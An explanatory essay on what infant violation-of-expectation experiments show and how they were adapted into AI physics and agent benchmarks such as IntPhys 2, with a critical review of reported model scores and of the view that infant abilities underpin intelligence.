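# What infant cognition can and cannot tell us about AI capability and risk

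## What infants know and how psychologists find out

An AI system can outperform specialists in mathematics and still score below a small child on some tests of how everyday objects behave. Many of those tests are based on experiments developmental psychologists designed for babies too young to speak. Knowing what the original experiments measure in babies helps us interpret an AI system's score.

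AI researchers use "capability" to mean something a system can do. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute directly to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A system's capability profile is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many tasks, and researchers call the profile jagged when it differs greatly from the typical human pattern. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they show under the conditions of a particular test, and most of the arguments about infants concern the gap between the two.

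### Searching for a hidden toy

Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory dominated the study of early childhood for much of the twentieth century, tested it by watching whether babies searched for hidden objects. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a baby younger than about nine months does not try to lift the cloth, despite being able to lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that, for a young infant, a toy stops existing when it disappears and starts existing again when it reappears.

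Babies who do lift the cloth still make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B, in full view, and the baby reaches for A again. Piaget took this as a sign that the baby still tied the object to the action that had uncovered it before. Other explanations don't assume that the baby misunderstands objects. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, listed factors that other researchers had linked to search errors at this stage: weak memory for locations, interference from earlier trials, and trouble inhibiting a repeated movement. Wilcox, Nadel and Rosser (1996), in *Location memory in healthy preterm and full-term infants*, described a more general possibility, that infants remember where an object is but cannot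 use that knowledge to guide their reach.

The cloth test may have the same problem. A baby has to move the cloth in order to grasp the toy, and Piaget observed that babies begin to combine actions in this way at about nine months, just when they begin searching. A baby could therefore fail because it can't coordinate the two actions. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried to avoid this problem by recording how infants' eyes followed objects that passed behind screens, but critics found flaws in the methods, and some of the results did not replicate.

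### The rotating screen

Baillargeon and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require infants to reach for or track objects. They sat 21 infants, averaging five months and 12 days old, on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lay flat on the stage floor and swung up and over through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge. The infants watched this until they were bored ("habituated"), which the researchers defined as looking for half as long on three consecutive trials as on the first three. This took about seven trials.

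The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and rotated the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror let the experimenters switch the infant's view in mid-swing to an identical stage with nothing in the screen's path. Each infant saw the two events alternately, up to three times each. Observers who could not see the stage recorded how long the infant looked.

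The impossible event repeats the familiar 180-degree swing, so infants who had forgotten the box and cared only about new movements should look longer at the possible event. Infants who knew that the box was still there should look longer at the impossible one. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and the overall preference disappeared. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object persists in its place and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

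Baillargeon (1987) tested younger infants in a follow-up, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*. Infants of four and a half months looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible event for 17.7. A control group, which saw no box on the stage, looked for 15.1 seconds at the full swing and 16.2 at the short one. Infants between three and a half and four months showed no overall difference, but those who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7), while slow habituators did not. Baillargeon found this split after looking at the data, so it needed replication, and it appeared again in a new group of 24 infants.

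In the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists show infants a possible event and a closely matched impossible one, and interpret longer looking at the impossible event as surprise. In versions built for machines, a model's prediction error is used in place of looking time. Researchers found that the habituation phase was optional. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a review of more than 35 years of such work, describes an experiment with test trials only. A gloved hand let go of a box in mid-air, and the box stayed put. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at this than at a box released on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

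### Core knowledge

Results like these led Elizabeth Spelke, a co-author of the 1985 study and now at Harvard, to the theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants start life with a few specialised systems, each for one kind of thing, and build the rest of their knowledge on them. She currently counts six, according to an extract from the preface to *What Babies Know* in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026). They deal with places, objects, number, the forms of living things, agents who act on purpose, and social beings who share experiences with one another. Spelke regards the first three as the best understood and presents the other three more tentatively.

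On this theory, a core system works from the first time an infant meets the things it represents and keeps working through adult life. The systems are also old in evolutionary terms, since Spelke finds some of them in fish and features of them in flies and worms. Each system handles only its own domain; the object system, for example, covers solid, cohesive things that move when something touches them, but not animals, which move by themselves. Each system is also coarse, so the place system registers ridges and valleys but not the colour of a floor. Spelke treats language as the distinctively human addition that lets children combine the contents of separate systems into new concepts.

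AI researchers have copied the object system most, and psychologists have estimated when its parts appear in infancy. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe the standard test of solidity, in which a ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall and the screen lifts to show the ball either on the near side of the wall or, impossibly, on the far side. To test continuity, the principle that an object travels along an unbroken path, Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) moved objects behind two separate screens, sometimes letting an object appear in the gap between them and sometimes not. When nothing appeared in the gap, four-month-olds' later looking suggested that they inferred two objects. In separate experiments, an object passed behind a single wide screen, taking either the right or the wrong time for its speed. Infants' looking gave no sign that they used the timing to tell one object from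 two.

| Expectation | Event that violates it | Youngest age in these studies | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solidity | A ball ends up beyond a wall | 2½ months | Margoni and colleagues; Perez and Feigenson |
| Permanence | A screen swings through a hidden box | 3½ months, fast habituators only | Baillargeon |
| Continuity | An object gets from one screen to the next without crossing the gap | 4 months | Spelke and colleagues |
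| Support | A released box stays in mid-air | 4½ months | Margoni and colleagues |
| Width of containers | A ball fits into a container half as wide | 6½ months | Margoni and colleagues |
| Size in collisions | A small cylinder knocks a toy further than a medium one did | 11 months | Margoni and colleagues |

The ages in the table are the youngest at which a study found an effect under favourable conditions, and infants' knowledge still has gaps well after those ages. Margoni and colleagues report that when an experimenter hid a purple toy in a container with room for only one toy, then took out an orange one, 12-month-olds were not surprised unless earlier events or words had drawn their attention to colour. Even adults do not always hold to the principles. In the experiments in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025), adults and four- to six-year-olds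 set aside solidity, continuity or contact after seeing just a few on-screen events that violated the principle. This may reflect how people treat events on screens more than how they treat physical objects, though most machine tests also take place on screens.

Brain imaging now offers evidence that does not depend on where a baby chooses to look. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned 130 awake two-month-olds and got usable data from 101, along with 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 familiar categories, and the researchers compared the patterns of brain activity for every pair of pictures. In the part of the visual cortex that adults use to recognise things, pictures from the same category already produced similar patterns at two months, even after the researchers controlled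 for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The patterns also separated animate from inanimate things, though only weakly at two months. The correlation between this division and the brain data was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Infants do not show this division in looking experiments until about ten months.

So an infant's brain can sort what it sees long before the baby's behaviour shows it, which gives some support to the view that search tests underrate infants. But the study did not test whether infants expect a hidden box to stop a screen, which is a different ability from grouping pictures. It also leaves open where the categories come from. An artificial neural network for vision arranged the same pictures in a similar way, and O'Doherty and colleagues infer that an infant could learn the relevant features from the statistics of what it sees.

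### What does looking time show?

The simplest objection to the rotating-screen result is that infants look at things for all sorts of reasons. They often prefer a familiar sight while they are still taking it in and a new one once they have finished. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that this alone could explain the finding, and they wrote the argument down as a model. Looking time starts from a general level L. A quantity CS is added if the screen's swing differs from the one in habituation and subtracted if it is the same; CB does the same job for the presence of the box; and P is added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. A positive CS is a taste for new movements, a negative CS a taste for familiar ones. After habituation to the plain 180-degree swing, the two critical events come out as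 follows:

- impossible event: L − CS + CB + P
- possible event: L + CS + CB − P

The difference in looking time between the original two events is 2P − 2CS. Infants may therefore look longer at the impossible event because they notice that it is impossible (P is positive) or because they have not finished looking at the familiar swing (CS is negative). Comparing only these two events cannot distinguish the explanations.

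Bogartz and colleagues tried to separate them by habituating 36 infants to one of three events and testing every infant on four. Adding P to the model explained nothing beyond what CS and CB already explained. The 12 infants who had the same habituation as in 1985 looked longer on average at the possible event (18.7 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.9 seconds), though the difference was not significant. A second experiment, with 52 infants, varied the number of familiarisation trials. After three trials infants looked longer at the familiar swing, and after seven they tended to look longer at the new one. When the familiar event was the 180-degree swing, three trials therefore reproduced Baillargeon's result and seven reversed it.

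This is good evidence that familiarity can produce the pattern, but the control conditions make it less clear that it did so in the original studies. With no box on the stage, CB and P affect both swings equally, so the difference in looking time between the swings is −2CS. In Baillargeon's 1987 control group, infants looked about one second longer at the more novel swing. With the box present, the difference was 11.5 seconds in the other direction. Under the model, CS was therefore close to zero and P accounts for most of the effect. Bogartz and colleagues have a partial answer, because they hold that preferences vary from infant to infant, and two groups of 12 might have differed. It is harder for them to explain why the infants who habituated quickly were the ones who looked longer at the impossible event. Margoni and colleagues point out that these infants should have been the least drawn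 to the familiar swing.

The psychologist Marshall Haith made a broader complaint, which Margoni and colleagues discuss at length. He argued that babies who watch an apparently impossible event may feel only a vague unease, with no idea what is wrong, and that a critic can always think of another low-level explanation for any one result. The best reply comes from experiments that keep the odd event the same and change what the infant knows. In one of them, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window and failed to appear in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. If they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which reveals how the trick is done, they looked equally long at both events. A vague unease at odd sights would not go away because infants had seen the second rabbit. Infants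 also handle the objects in ways that fit the violation. The introduction to *Quantifying ‘surprise’ in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)* cites work in which they banged toys that had seemed to pass through a wall and dropped toys that had seemed to float.

Baillargeon and her co-authors acknowledge that their 2024 review is not neutral. They grant that longer looking proves nothing without controls. They also list many reasons why an infant who has the knowledge might fail to show it, such as too many trials, too few trials, tiredness or a stressful laboratory. They tentatively suggest that wariness, distress or divided attention could explain the few studies in which infants looked longer at the expected event. Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because researchers can count a success as evidence of the knowledge without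 counting a failure as evidence against it.

Pooling data from many studies avoids some of these problems. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and about 1.7 seconds longer at an expected but visually new event than at the last thing they had seen before the test. The two effects were similar in size, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, but different factors predicted them. Habituation strengthened the response to visual novelty but not the response to unexpected events, and only the latter was weaker in studies of older infants. If infants looked longer at unexpected events only because those events were visually new, the same factors should have predicted both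 effects. One test for publication bias suggested that studies with weak surprise effects were missing from the record, while another found no sign of bias. The surprise effect is therefore probably real but small, and much less than the 11.5 seconds reported in 1987.

Psychologists disagree about what to do about this. Paulus (2022) argues that they should stop using the method, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it. Some researchers hoped pupil size would be a cleaner measure, but so far it has not resolved the method's problems. A 2025 study of nine- to ten-month-olds is titled *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*. The perceptual explanation depends on infants' shift from familiar to new sights, which is also uncertain enough that a large collaboration, *ManyBabies 5*, set out to test it.

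Margoni and colleagues defend the method but describe a limit that matters for any comparison with a machine. They hold that an experiment of this kind shows only whether infants of one age have one particular expectation. If the gap in looking time is twice as large in one task as in another, that does not show that the infants were twice as surprised or held the expectation more firmly.

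## How infant experiments became tests for machines

Most machine versions of a looking-time study use prediction error in place of the seconds a baby spends looking. Researchers show the model part of a video, have it predict the next part, and measure how far the prediction is from what the video actually shows.

### The surprise score

A video world model is a network that learns from large amounts of video to predict missing or future parts of it. Some predict pixels, while others predict an internal code, a list of numbers the network has learned to use as a summary of each patch of the picture.

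Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, describe how they run such a model on IntPhys, an early benchmark of this kind. They keep every second frame of a 100-frame video, which leaves 50, and slide a window of 16 frames along it two frames at a time. In each of the 18 windows the model sees the first few frames and predicts the code for the rest. Xu and Cai average the absolute errors within each window and then across the windows, which gives a single error, E, for the whole video. They do this for a possible video and for an impossible one that matches it in everything except the violation, and then subtract:

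S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

S is the surprise score. If it is positive, the model predicted the impossible video less well than the possible one, and the pair counts as correct.

As an example, take a scene from IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark, in which a silver ball rolls down a path towards a brick. In the possible video the ball hits the brick and changes course. In the impossible video it rolls straight through. Suppose there are only four windows, with the following errors (the numbers are illustrative):

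| Window | Error, possible video | Error, impossible video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball starts to roll | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ball nears the brick | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ball reaches the brick | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Ball rolls on | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Average (E) | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Here S = 0.38 − 0.32 = +0.06, and the model gets the pair right because S is positive. The size of S doesn't affect the result, and one real pair in Xu and Cai's tests passed under this averaging with a score of 0.0007. Ignoring the size of the gap is consistent with Margoni and colleagues' view of looking times.

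A model whose errors are unrelated to physics will produce a positive S about as often as a negative one, so chance is 50%. The better benchmarks film each scene four ways so that a model with a simple visual bias also scores 50%. In the example, the other two videos have no brick, so the ball that rolls straight on is possible and the ball that swerves is impossible. A model that predicts every swerve poorly, with or without a brick, gets the first pair wrong, because the swerving ball is the possible one there, and the second pair right, so it scores 50%. This crossed design serves the same purpose as the no-box control group in Baillargeon's experiments.

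Researchers cannot always compute a prediction error. A multimodal language model, which takes images or video as well as text, usually answers in words, so researchers show it one video at a time and ask whether the events are physically plausible. Half of the videos show possible events, and chance is again 50%. But judging a single video is harder than comparing two, because the model has no matched video for comparison.

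### Physics tests from 2018 to 2022

The launch results of these four tests are now history, though researchers still use the designs.

Ronan Riochet and colleagues released the IntPhys test in 2018. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes its three blocks. In the first, on object permanence, an object vanishes behind a screen. In the second, it changes shape while out of view, and in the third, it reappears somewhere its motion could not have taken it. Riochet's team supplied about 15,000 training videos, all of possible events, so a model had to learn the regularities without seeing a violation, much as an infant does. The team's own networks did fairly well when the violation happened in plain view, but fell towards chance when a screen hid it.

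That gap had closed by 2025. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report in *IntPhys 2* that V-JEPA, a video world model from Meta that predicts an internal code, scored 98.3% on the original test. They considered that test saturated, and thought the plain walls it used as screens looked artificial enough to have lowered human scores.

In 2019, Kevin Smith and colleagues published ADEPT, which is both a model and a set of test videos. The model has much more built-in structure than V-JEPA. One part turns each frame into a rough list of objects and their positions. A physics engine, like the software that moves objects in a video game, then simulates many slightly different ways those objects might move next. ADEPT's surprise is high when what happens next is improbable under all of the simulations. The test videos covered eight scenarios, including a version of Baillargeon's rotating screen.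 Smith's team asked adults to rate how surprising each video was and compared the ratings with the model's surprise. ADEPT matched the adults' ratings fairly well, but the ordinary neural networks in the comparison did not.

A physics engine already contains the rule that solid things do not pass through each other, so ADEPT could not show how anyone might learn it. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied how a model could learn such rules. Their Physical Concepts dataset has around 300,000 computer-generated training videos and separate test videos for five concepts: continuity, persistence, solidity, unchangeableness (an object keeps its properties) and directional inertia (a moving object does not change direction without a cause). Their model, PLATO, has no physics engine. It receives each frame and an outline of every object, encodes each object as a separate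 short code, and learns to predict the next codes from the earlier ones.

Piloto's team compared PLATO with plain networks of similar capacity that encoded the whole image as a single representation. After the same training, PLATO's prediction error rose for impossible events in all five concepts, while the plain networks did not show this effect reliably. PLATO showed it after training on as little as 28 hours of video. Piloto's team concluded that learning intuitive physics depends on representing the world as separate objects, which fits Spelke's account of the object system. But PLATO received the object outlines as input, and working out where one object ends and the next begins is a large part of an infant's problem.

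Later results complicate the conclusion, because V-JEPA nearly solved IntPhys without a separate code for each object. Results on the Physical Concepts videos are more mixed. Xu and Cai ran four V-JEPA models on them, and all four scored below 50% on directional inertia. On continuity, a model trained on head-camera recordings of three young children scored about 80%, and a much larger one trained on two million internet videos scored about 68%. The first model's score fell to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the error at the place and time of the violation, which is one reason researchers now argue about what the surprise score measures.

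InfLevel, also from 2022, is the physics benchmark closest to infant laboratory experiments. Luca Weihs, Baillargeon and others developed it to test continuity, solidity and gravity, partly using film of real objects. Most of the networks available to Weihs's team could recognise actions in a video but could not predict the next frame, so the team used each network to measure how unusual the impossible videos were compared with normal ones. Across ten network designs and 60 experiments, results were at or near chance on all three principles. Bordes and colleagues note that later predictive models do well on one of the InfLevel tasks but stay close to chance on others.

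### Expectations about agents

The physics tests cover only one of Spelke's core systems. Two benchmarks from 2021 cover another, the system for agents. Both had support from Machine Common Sense, a programme the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2018.

DARPA planned two routes to common sense. On the first, teams would build models that learned about objects, agents and places from experience, and compare their abilities with those of children from birth to 18 months. On the second, teams would build systems that learned by reading the web and could answer everyday questions. The first route came more or less directly from the theory of core knowledge, so the theory shaped which abilities researchers measured in machines. Developmental psychologists helped to build the models and write the tests. Spelke worked with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of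 Technology (MIT), and Moira Dillon worked with machine learning researchers at New York University. Alongside the looking tests, the evaluators for Machine Common Sense used a version of Piaget's search task, in which software agents had to find hidden objects in simulated rooms.

Tianmin Shu and colleagues, including Spelke, built AGENT at MIT. Its 3,360 trials are short 3D animations in which a simple figure moves around obstacles towards objects. Each trial starts with familiarisation, as many infant experiments do. For example, the figure might jump over a wall to reach its goal. The wall is then removed. In the expected test video, the figure walks straight to the goal, and in the surprising one it makes the same jump with nothing in the way. Other trials test whether a model expects a figure to keep pursuing the object it preferred before, to take a detour only for a reason, and to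 put more effort into reaching things it values more. A model passes a pair of videos if it gives the surprising one the higher surprise rating.

Shu's team tried two models. One had built-in knowledge of physics and of how an agent plans, and inferred the figure's likely goals from its movements. The other was a neural network that learned from examples. The network did well on the kinds of trial it had trained on, but much less well on new ones. The planning model came close to human ratings throughout. As with ADEPT, the model with the most built-in structure behaved most like people, but its designers had supplied much of the knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

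The other benchmark is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Dillon designed so that infants and machines could watch the same videos. The videos show a shape moving around a simple grid, seen from above. In one task, the shape goes to the same one of two objects several times, and then the objects swap places. A viewer who thinks the shape wants that object should be surprised if the shape goes to the old location, where the other object now is. In another task, the shape takes a long route around a barrier and then takes the same route after the barrier is gone.

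In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues directly compared 11-month-old infants with several neural networks that had first trained on thousands of simpler episodes. The infants expected the shape to seek an object rather than a place, and to take an efficient route. The networks did not reproduce this pattern. This is one of the few studies in which infants and models faced the same material, so it is stronger evidence of a difference than a benchmark that borrows its idea from an infant study but tests only machines. It does not show that the difference was permanent or even hard to remove. In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already solved most of the same benchmark with a model that, like the planning model in AGENT, had built-in assumptions about goals and efficient action.

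### IntPhys 2 at its launch

By 2025 the original IntPhys had become too easy for the best video models, and in June Bordes and colleagues at Meta released a harder version. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, which the team made with Unreal Engine, software for building video games. It tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that an object keeps its shape and structure. Every violation involves an object going out of view. In some scenes a cup or a cloth covers the object, and in others the camera turns away and back, which is closer to how people lose sight of things in daily life.

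The videos come in sets of four, crossed as described above. A debugging set has five scenes, and the main set has 253 at three levels of difficulty, from coloured spheres on a tiled floor to realistic objects in cluttered places. Meta published the videos for another 86 scenes but withheld the answers so that nobody could train on them.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
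| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Human annotators | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The first four models in the table are predictive, and Bordes and colleagues scored them on pairs of videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, multimodal language models from Google and OpenAI, judged one video at a time.

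The models' main-set scores are generous, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. On the main set's 506 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 46% and 54%. V-JEPA 2 scored higher, at 57.5%, but reporting the best of a dozen runs would raise even the score of a model that guessed. The held-out score comes from a single run on 172 pairs, where guessing would usually give between about 43% and 57%. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% is within that range. At launch, the evidence that the best predictive model had learned anything relevant to these scenes was weak.

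Bordes and colleagues think that memory explains part of the drop in scores from the original test. Objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2, and the predictive models take in only 16 to 32 frames at a time. Researchers have to skip frames to fit more of a video into that window, which makes the motion jerky. Most of the multimodal models did worse when they received more frames, and their scores changed with the wording of the question. Models could also change their answer between two versions of a scene that differed only in details people would hardly notice, such as the clouds. A low score could therefore result from limited memory or the wording of the prompt, as well as from a poor grasp of physics.

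The human figure of 96.4% should also be interpreted with care. Annotators first watched ten plausible videos, much like familiarisation in an infant study, and then rated others from one to four. Three people rated each video, and the majority decided. Each annotator saw all four videos of a scene and could compare them, which the language models could not do.

No infants took the test. Infant studies report a group's average looking times, not accuracy, so there is no infant score to compare with the 96%. Kunin and colleagues' surprise effect of 0.29 standard deviations does allow a rough conversion. If the differences between individual looks followed a bell curve with that average and spread, an infant would look longer at the unexpected event about 61% of the time. These assumptions may not hold, and an infant's attention is much noisier than a model's error. Even so, a baby scored the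 same way as V-JEPA 2 might not do much better than the model. The gap of about 40 points in IntPhys 2 is between models and attentive people who were given instructions.

### Scores since the launch

A year later, models not specially trained on the test had made little progress. *PhiZero* (2026) introduced a video model that turns each clip into a sequence of symbols for how the scene changes and chooses the video in each pair with the more probable sequence. The model scored 56.3% in July 2026.

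Other researchers asked whether a network contains information about plausibility that its prediction error does not reveal. Without changing the network, they train a small classifier on its internal activity, using videos labelled possible or impossible, and then test the classifier on new videos. In June 2026, Esmati and colleagues applied this method to three video generators and four networks from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families. Their classifiers judged single videos and were right roughly 55% to 68% of the time, depending on the network and the principle. On the older IntPhys and InfLevel, the same method averaged 81.3% with the best generator. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested simple linear classifiers on new scenes from IntPhys 2. The classifiers were right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2%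 with VideoMAE 2.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score of 73.9% with VideoMAE. Its scoring is stricter, because a scene counts only if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones. Random guessing would achieve this one time in six. But the classifier was also more powerful, since it could follow the network's activity over time. A linear classifier on the same network scored 31.4% by the same rule, so the result depends heavily on the classifier. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 55% to 68%. None of these scores measures surprise, either. The classifiers learn what to look for from labels, which infants in looking-time studies don't get.

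The score closest to human performance is 93.3%, which Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) report in *GEOPHYS*. Their method uses four networks trained on still images and no video. Each network turns every frame into a list of numbers, which the researchers treat as a point in space, so a video becomes a path. They expected impossible videos to produce jerkier paths than plausible ones. For each network they picked one measure of jerkiness, such as how much the speed varies or how sharply the path turns, and they counted the video with the jerkier path as the impossible one.

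Individually, the four networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, a few points above V-JEPA 2. A majority vote among them reached 77.5%. The 93.3% score comes from an "OR" rule, which Internò and colleagues describe as trusting whichever network is most confident about the pair.

Internò and colleagues call the method training-free. They did not train the networks any further, but they did use labels. They chose the measure for each network by its accuracy on labelled pairs from another benchmark, LikePhys. They also chose which layer of each network to read, using different layers for the two benchmarks. In their appendix, they rank the layers by accuracy on IntPhys 2 and refer to this ranking when explaining their choice, so the answers to the test seem to have influenced the set-up. That could add a few points to each network's score, but not enough to raise it from 60% to 93%.

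The combination rule matters more, and the published figures do not fit its description very well. If four networks of this accuracy made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs. A score of 93.3% is what one might expect if the networks' errors overlapped somewhat and a pair counted as correct whenever any network got it right. That method would be unusable, because someone would need the answer to know which network was right. The results on some small sets of videos from brain studies also suggest this rule, since no single network got more than 11 of those 18 pairs right, yet the combination got all 18. The majority-vote score looks high as well. Networks with independent errors and about 60% accuracy would reach roughly 66% if ties were settled by a coin toss.

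The results are also inconsistent. The combined score is 93.3% overall but 85.3%, 92.0% and 89.9% on the easy, medium and hard scenes, and no average of those three can come to 93.3%. One individual network likewise scores 61.7% overall but no more than 52.9% at any level of difficulty. The idea that the "OR" rule counts any correct network is an inference from these tables, and checking Internò and colleagues' code could show it to be wrong. Until someone repeats the result with a rule that does not need the answers, the 93.3% is poor evidence that machines have caught up with people on this test. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks represent physics. They point out that a video played backwards traces the same path as the original, so their measures cannot tell the two apart.

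The largest gap in the record is for the newest multimodal models. *PhiZero* and *GEOPHYS*, both from mid-2026, still take their multimodal comparisons on IntPhys 2 from the scores that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash got when the benchmark was launched. Those models are several generations old, and their near-chance results are little evidence of how a current model would do. A related task in *PhysVista* (2026), in which a model has to pick out the physical principles that a scene violates, gives a hint. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose exactly the right options 20.5% of the time, up from 14.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.2, and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 21.0%. Naming every broken principle is much harder than noticing that something is wrong, so a model that scores 20% on this task could still do much better on IntPhys 2.

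## The view that infant abilities are the foundation of intelligence

Many of the people who build or cite infant tests for machines think a low score reveals a weakness that affects everything else a system does. Their reasoning starts from child development and goes roughly like this:

1. A few abilities appear in infancy, before language or schooling. They include expectations about how objects move and about what other agents want.
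2. People build their later abilities on these early ones.
3. A system without the early abilities may do well in situations that resemble its training, but it will be brittle, meaning that it fails unpredictably when a situation is new.
4. Tests of infant abilities therefore reveal weaknesses that exams and other tests of adult skill hide.

Supporters disagree about which early ability matters most. Spelke emphasises knowledge of a few basic domains. The computer scientist Yann LeCun emphasises learning to predict what will happen next, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasises exploration.

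### Start-up software

The best-known version of the first two steps comes from Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They describe what infants understand about objects and agents as developmental "start-up software". They concentrate on it because abilities that are present early are available for later learning, and because, they argue, the earlier an ability appears, the more likely it is to be foundational. They take no position on whether infants are born with this software or acquire it in their first months, since later learning could draw on it either way.

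The fact that an ability appears early is weak evidence that later abilities depend on it. Babies get teeth before they learn to count, but counting doesn't depend on teeth. To support the view, we need cases in which a later ability uses an early one. Lake and colleagues offer the example of Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds and bears. A newcomer who watches an experienced player avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one. That inference relies on seeing the player as someone with goals, which infants already do when they watch people and simple moving figures.

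Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play of the game Frostbite and matched a professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice. DQN, a game-playing network from DeepMind that started with almost no built-in knowledge, scored less than a tenth as well as the professional after 924 hours of play, though later versions came close. Lake and colleagues were more interested in what happens when the goal changes. A person who can play Frostbite can also try for the lowest possible score, touch every floe exactly once, or beat a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass them. DQN had learned which moves raised the score for a given screen image, so it would have needed retraining for a new goal, or even for new colours. The point about new goals is out of date, because a current AI agent can take a new goal from a written instruction, but that doesn't show that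 it would handle the goal as well as a person.

The paper also explains why a large stock of learned shortcuts might not be enough. Suppose one figure is moving towards a box and another blocks it. Infants and adults are likely to see the second figure as hindering the first, and a system could reach the same answer with a rule that blocking is bad. But if the box contains something harmful, the second figure is protecting the first. If the first figure knows about the harm and wants the box anyway, the second is being paternalistic. The rule needs a new exception for each of these cases, whereas someone who understands goals and beliefs can work them all out from the same few ideas.

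Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, apply this reasoning to language models. They start from two common complaints, that models fail at tasks people find trivial and that their performance on hard tasks can fall sharply when a small detail changes. They think both problems arise because a model's complex skills don't rest on simple ones. Children's arithmetic, by contrast, has a physical basis. Piaget found that young children think a row of coins contains more coins when someone spreads it out, and learning that the number stays the same prepares them for more abstract work with numbers. Luo and colleagues admit that their explanation holds only if language models develop somewhat as people do. If intelligence can have more than one kind of foundation, a model might not need the one people have.

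Language is the hardest case for the claim that later abilities depend on early ones. Lake and colleagues wrote that language builds on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, and they hoped that work on those abilities would help machines acquire it. Language models then learned to write fluently from text, without anything like infancy. A supporter can reply that this fluency is brittle, but would then be making the weaker claim that machines need the early abilities to have the later ones reliably, not to have them at all.

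### LeCun's argument from babies and animals

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to start a company, AMI Labs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed the position paper he published later that year. In his account, babies spend their first few months mostly watching, and they learn that the world has three dimensions, that some objects are in front of others and that hidden objects still exist. At around nine months, they learn that unsupported objects fall. Infants in the looking-time studies reacted to a floating box at half that age, so the age of a milestone depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

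LeCun thinks this watching produces a world model, which fills in what the senses miss and predicts what could plausibly happen next. He suggests that common sense may be a collection of such models. Animals also seem to learn a great deal about the world this way, without language. LeCun concludes that common sense comes from observation and action, and that text is a poor substitute.

LeCun's favourite illustration is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. A new driver who has never driven on snow knows that snow is slippery and can foresee a skid. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a more recent comparison that LeCun made at a conference in Paris in July 2026, where he said that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as the largest language model. His point is that years of watching let people learn later skills from very little practice. Lake and colleagues made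 the same argument when critics called it unfair to compare an experienced person with a network that starts from nothing. They agreed that people start with far more, and said that this was their point.

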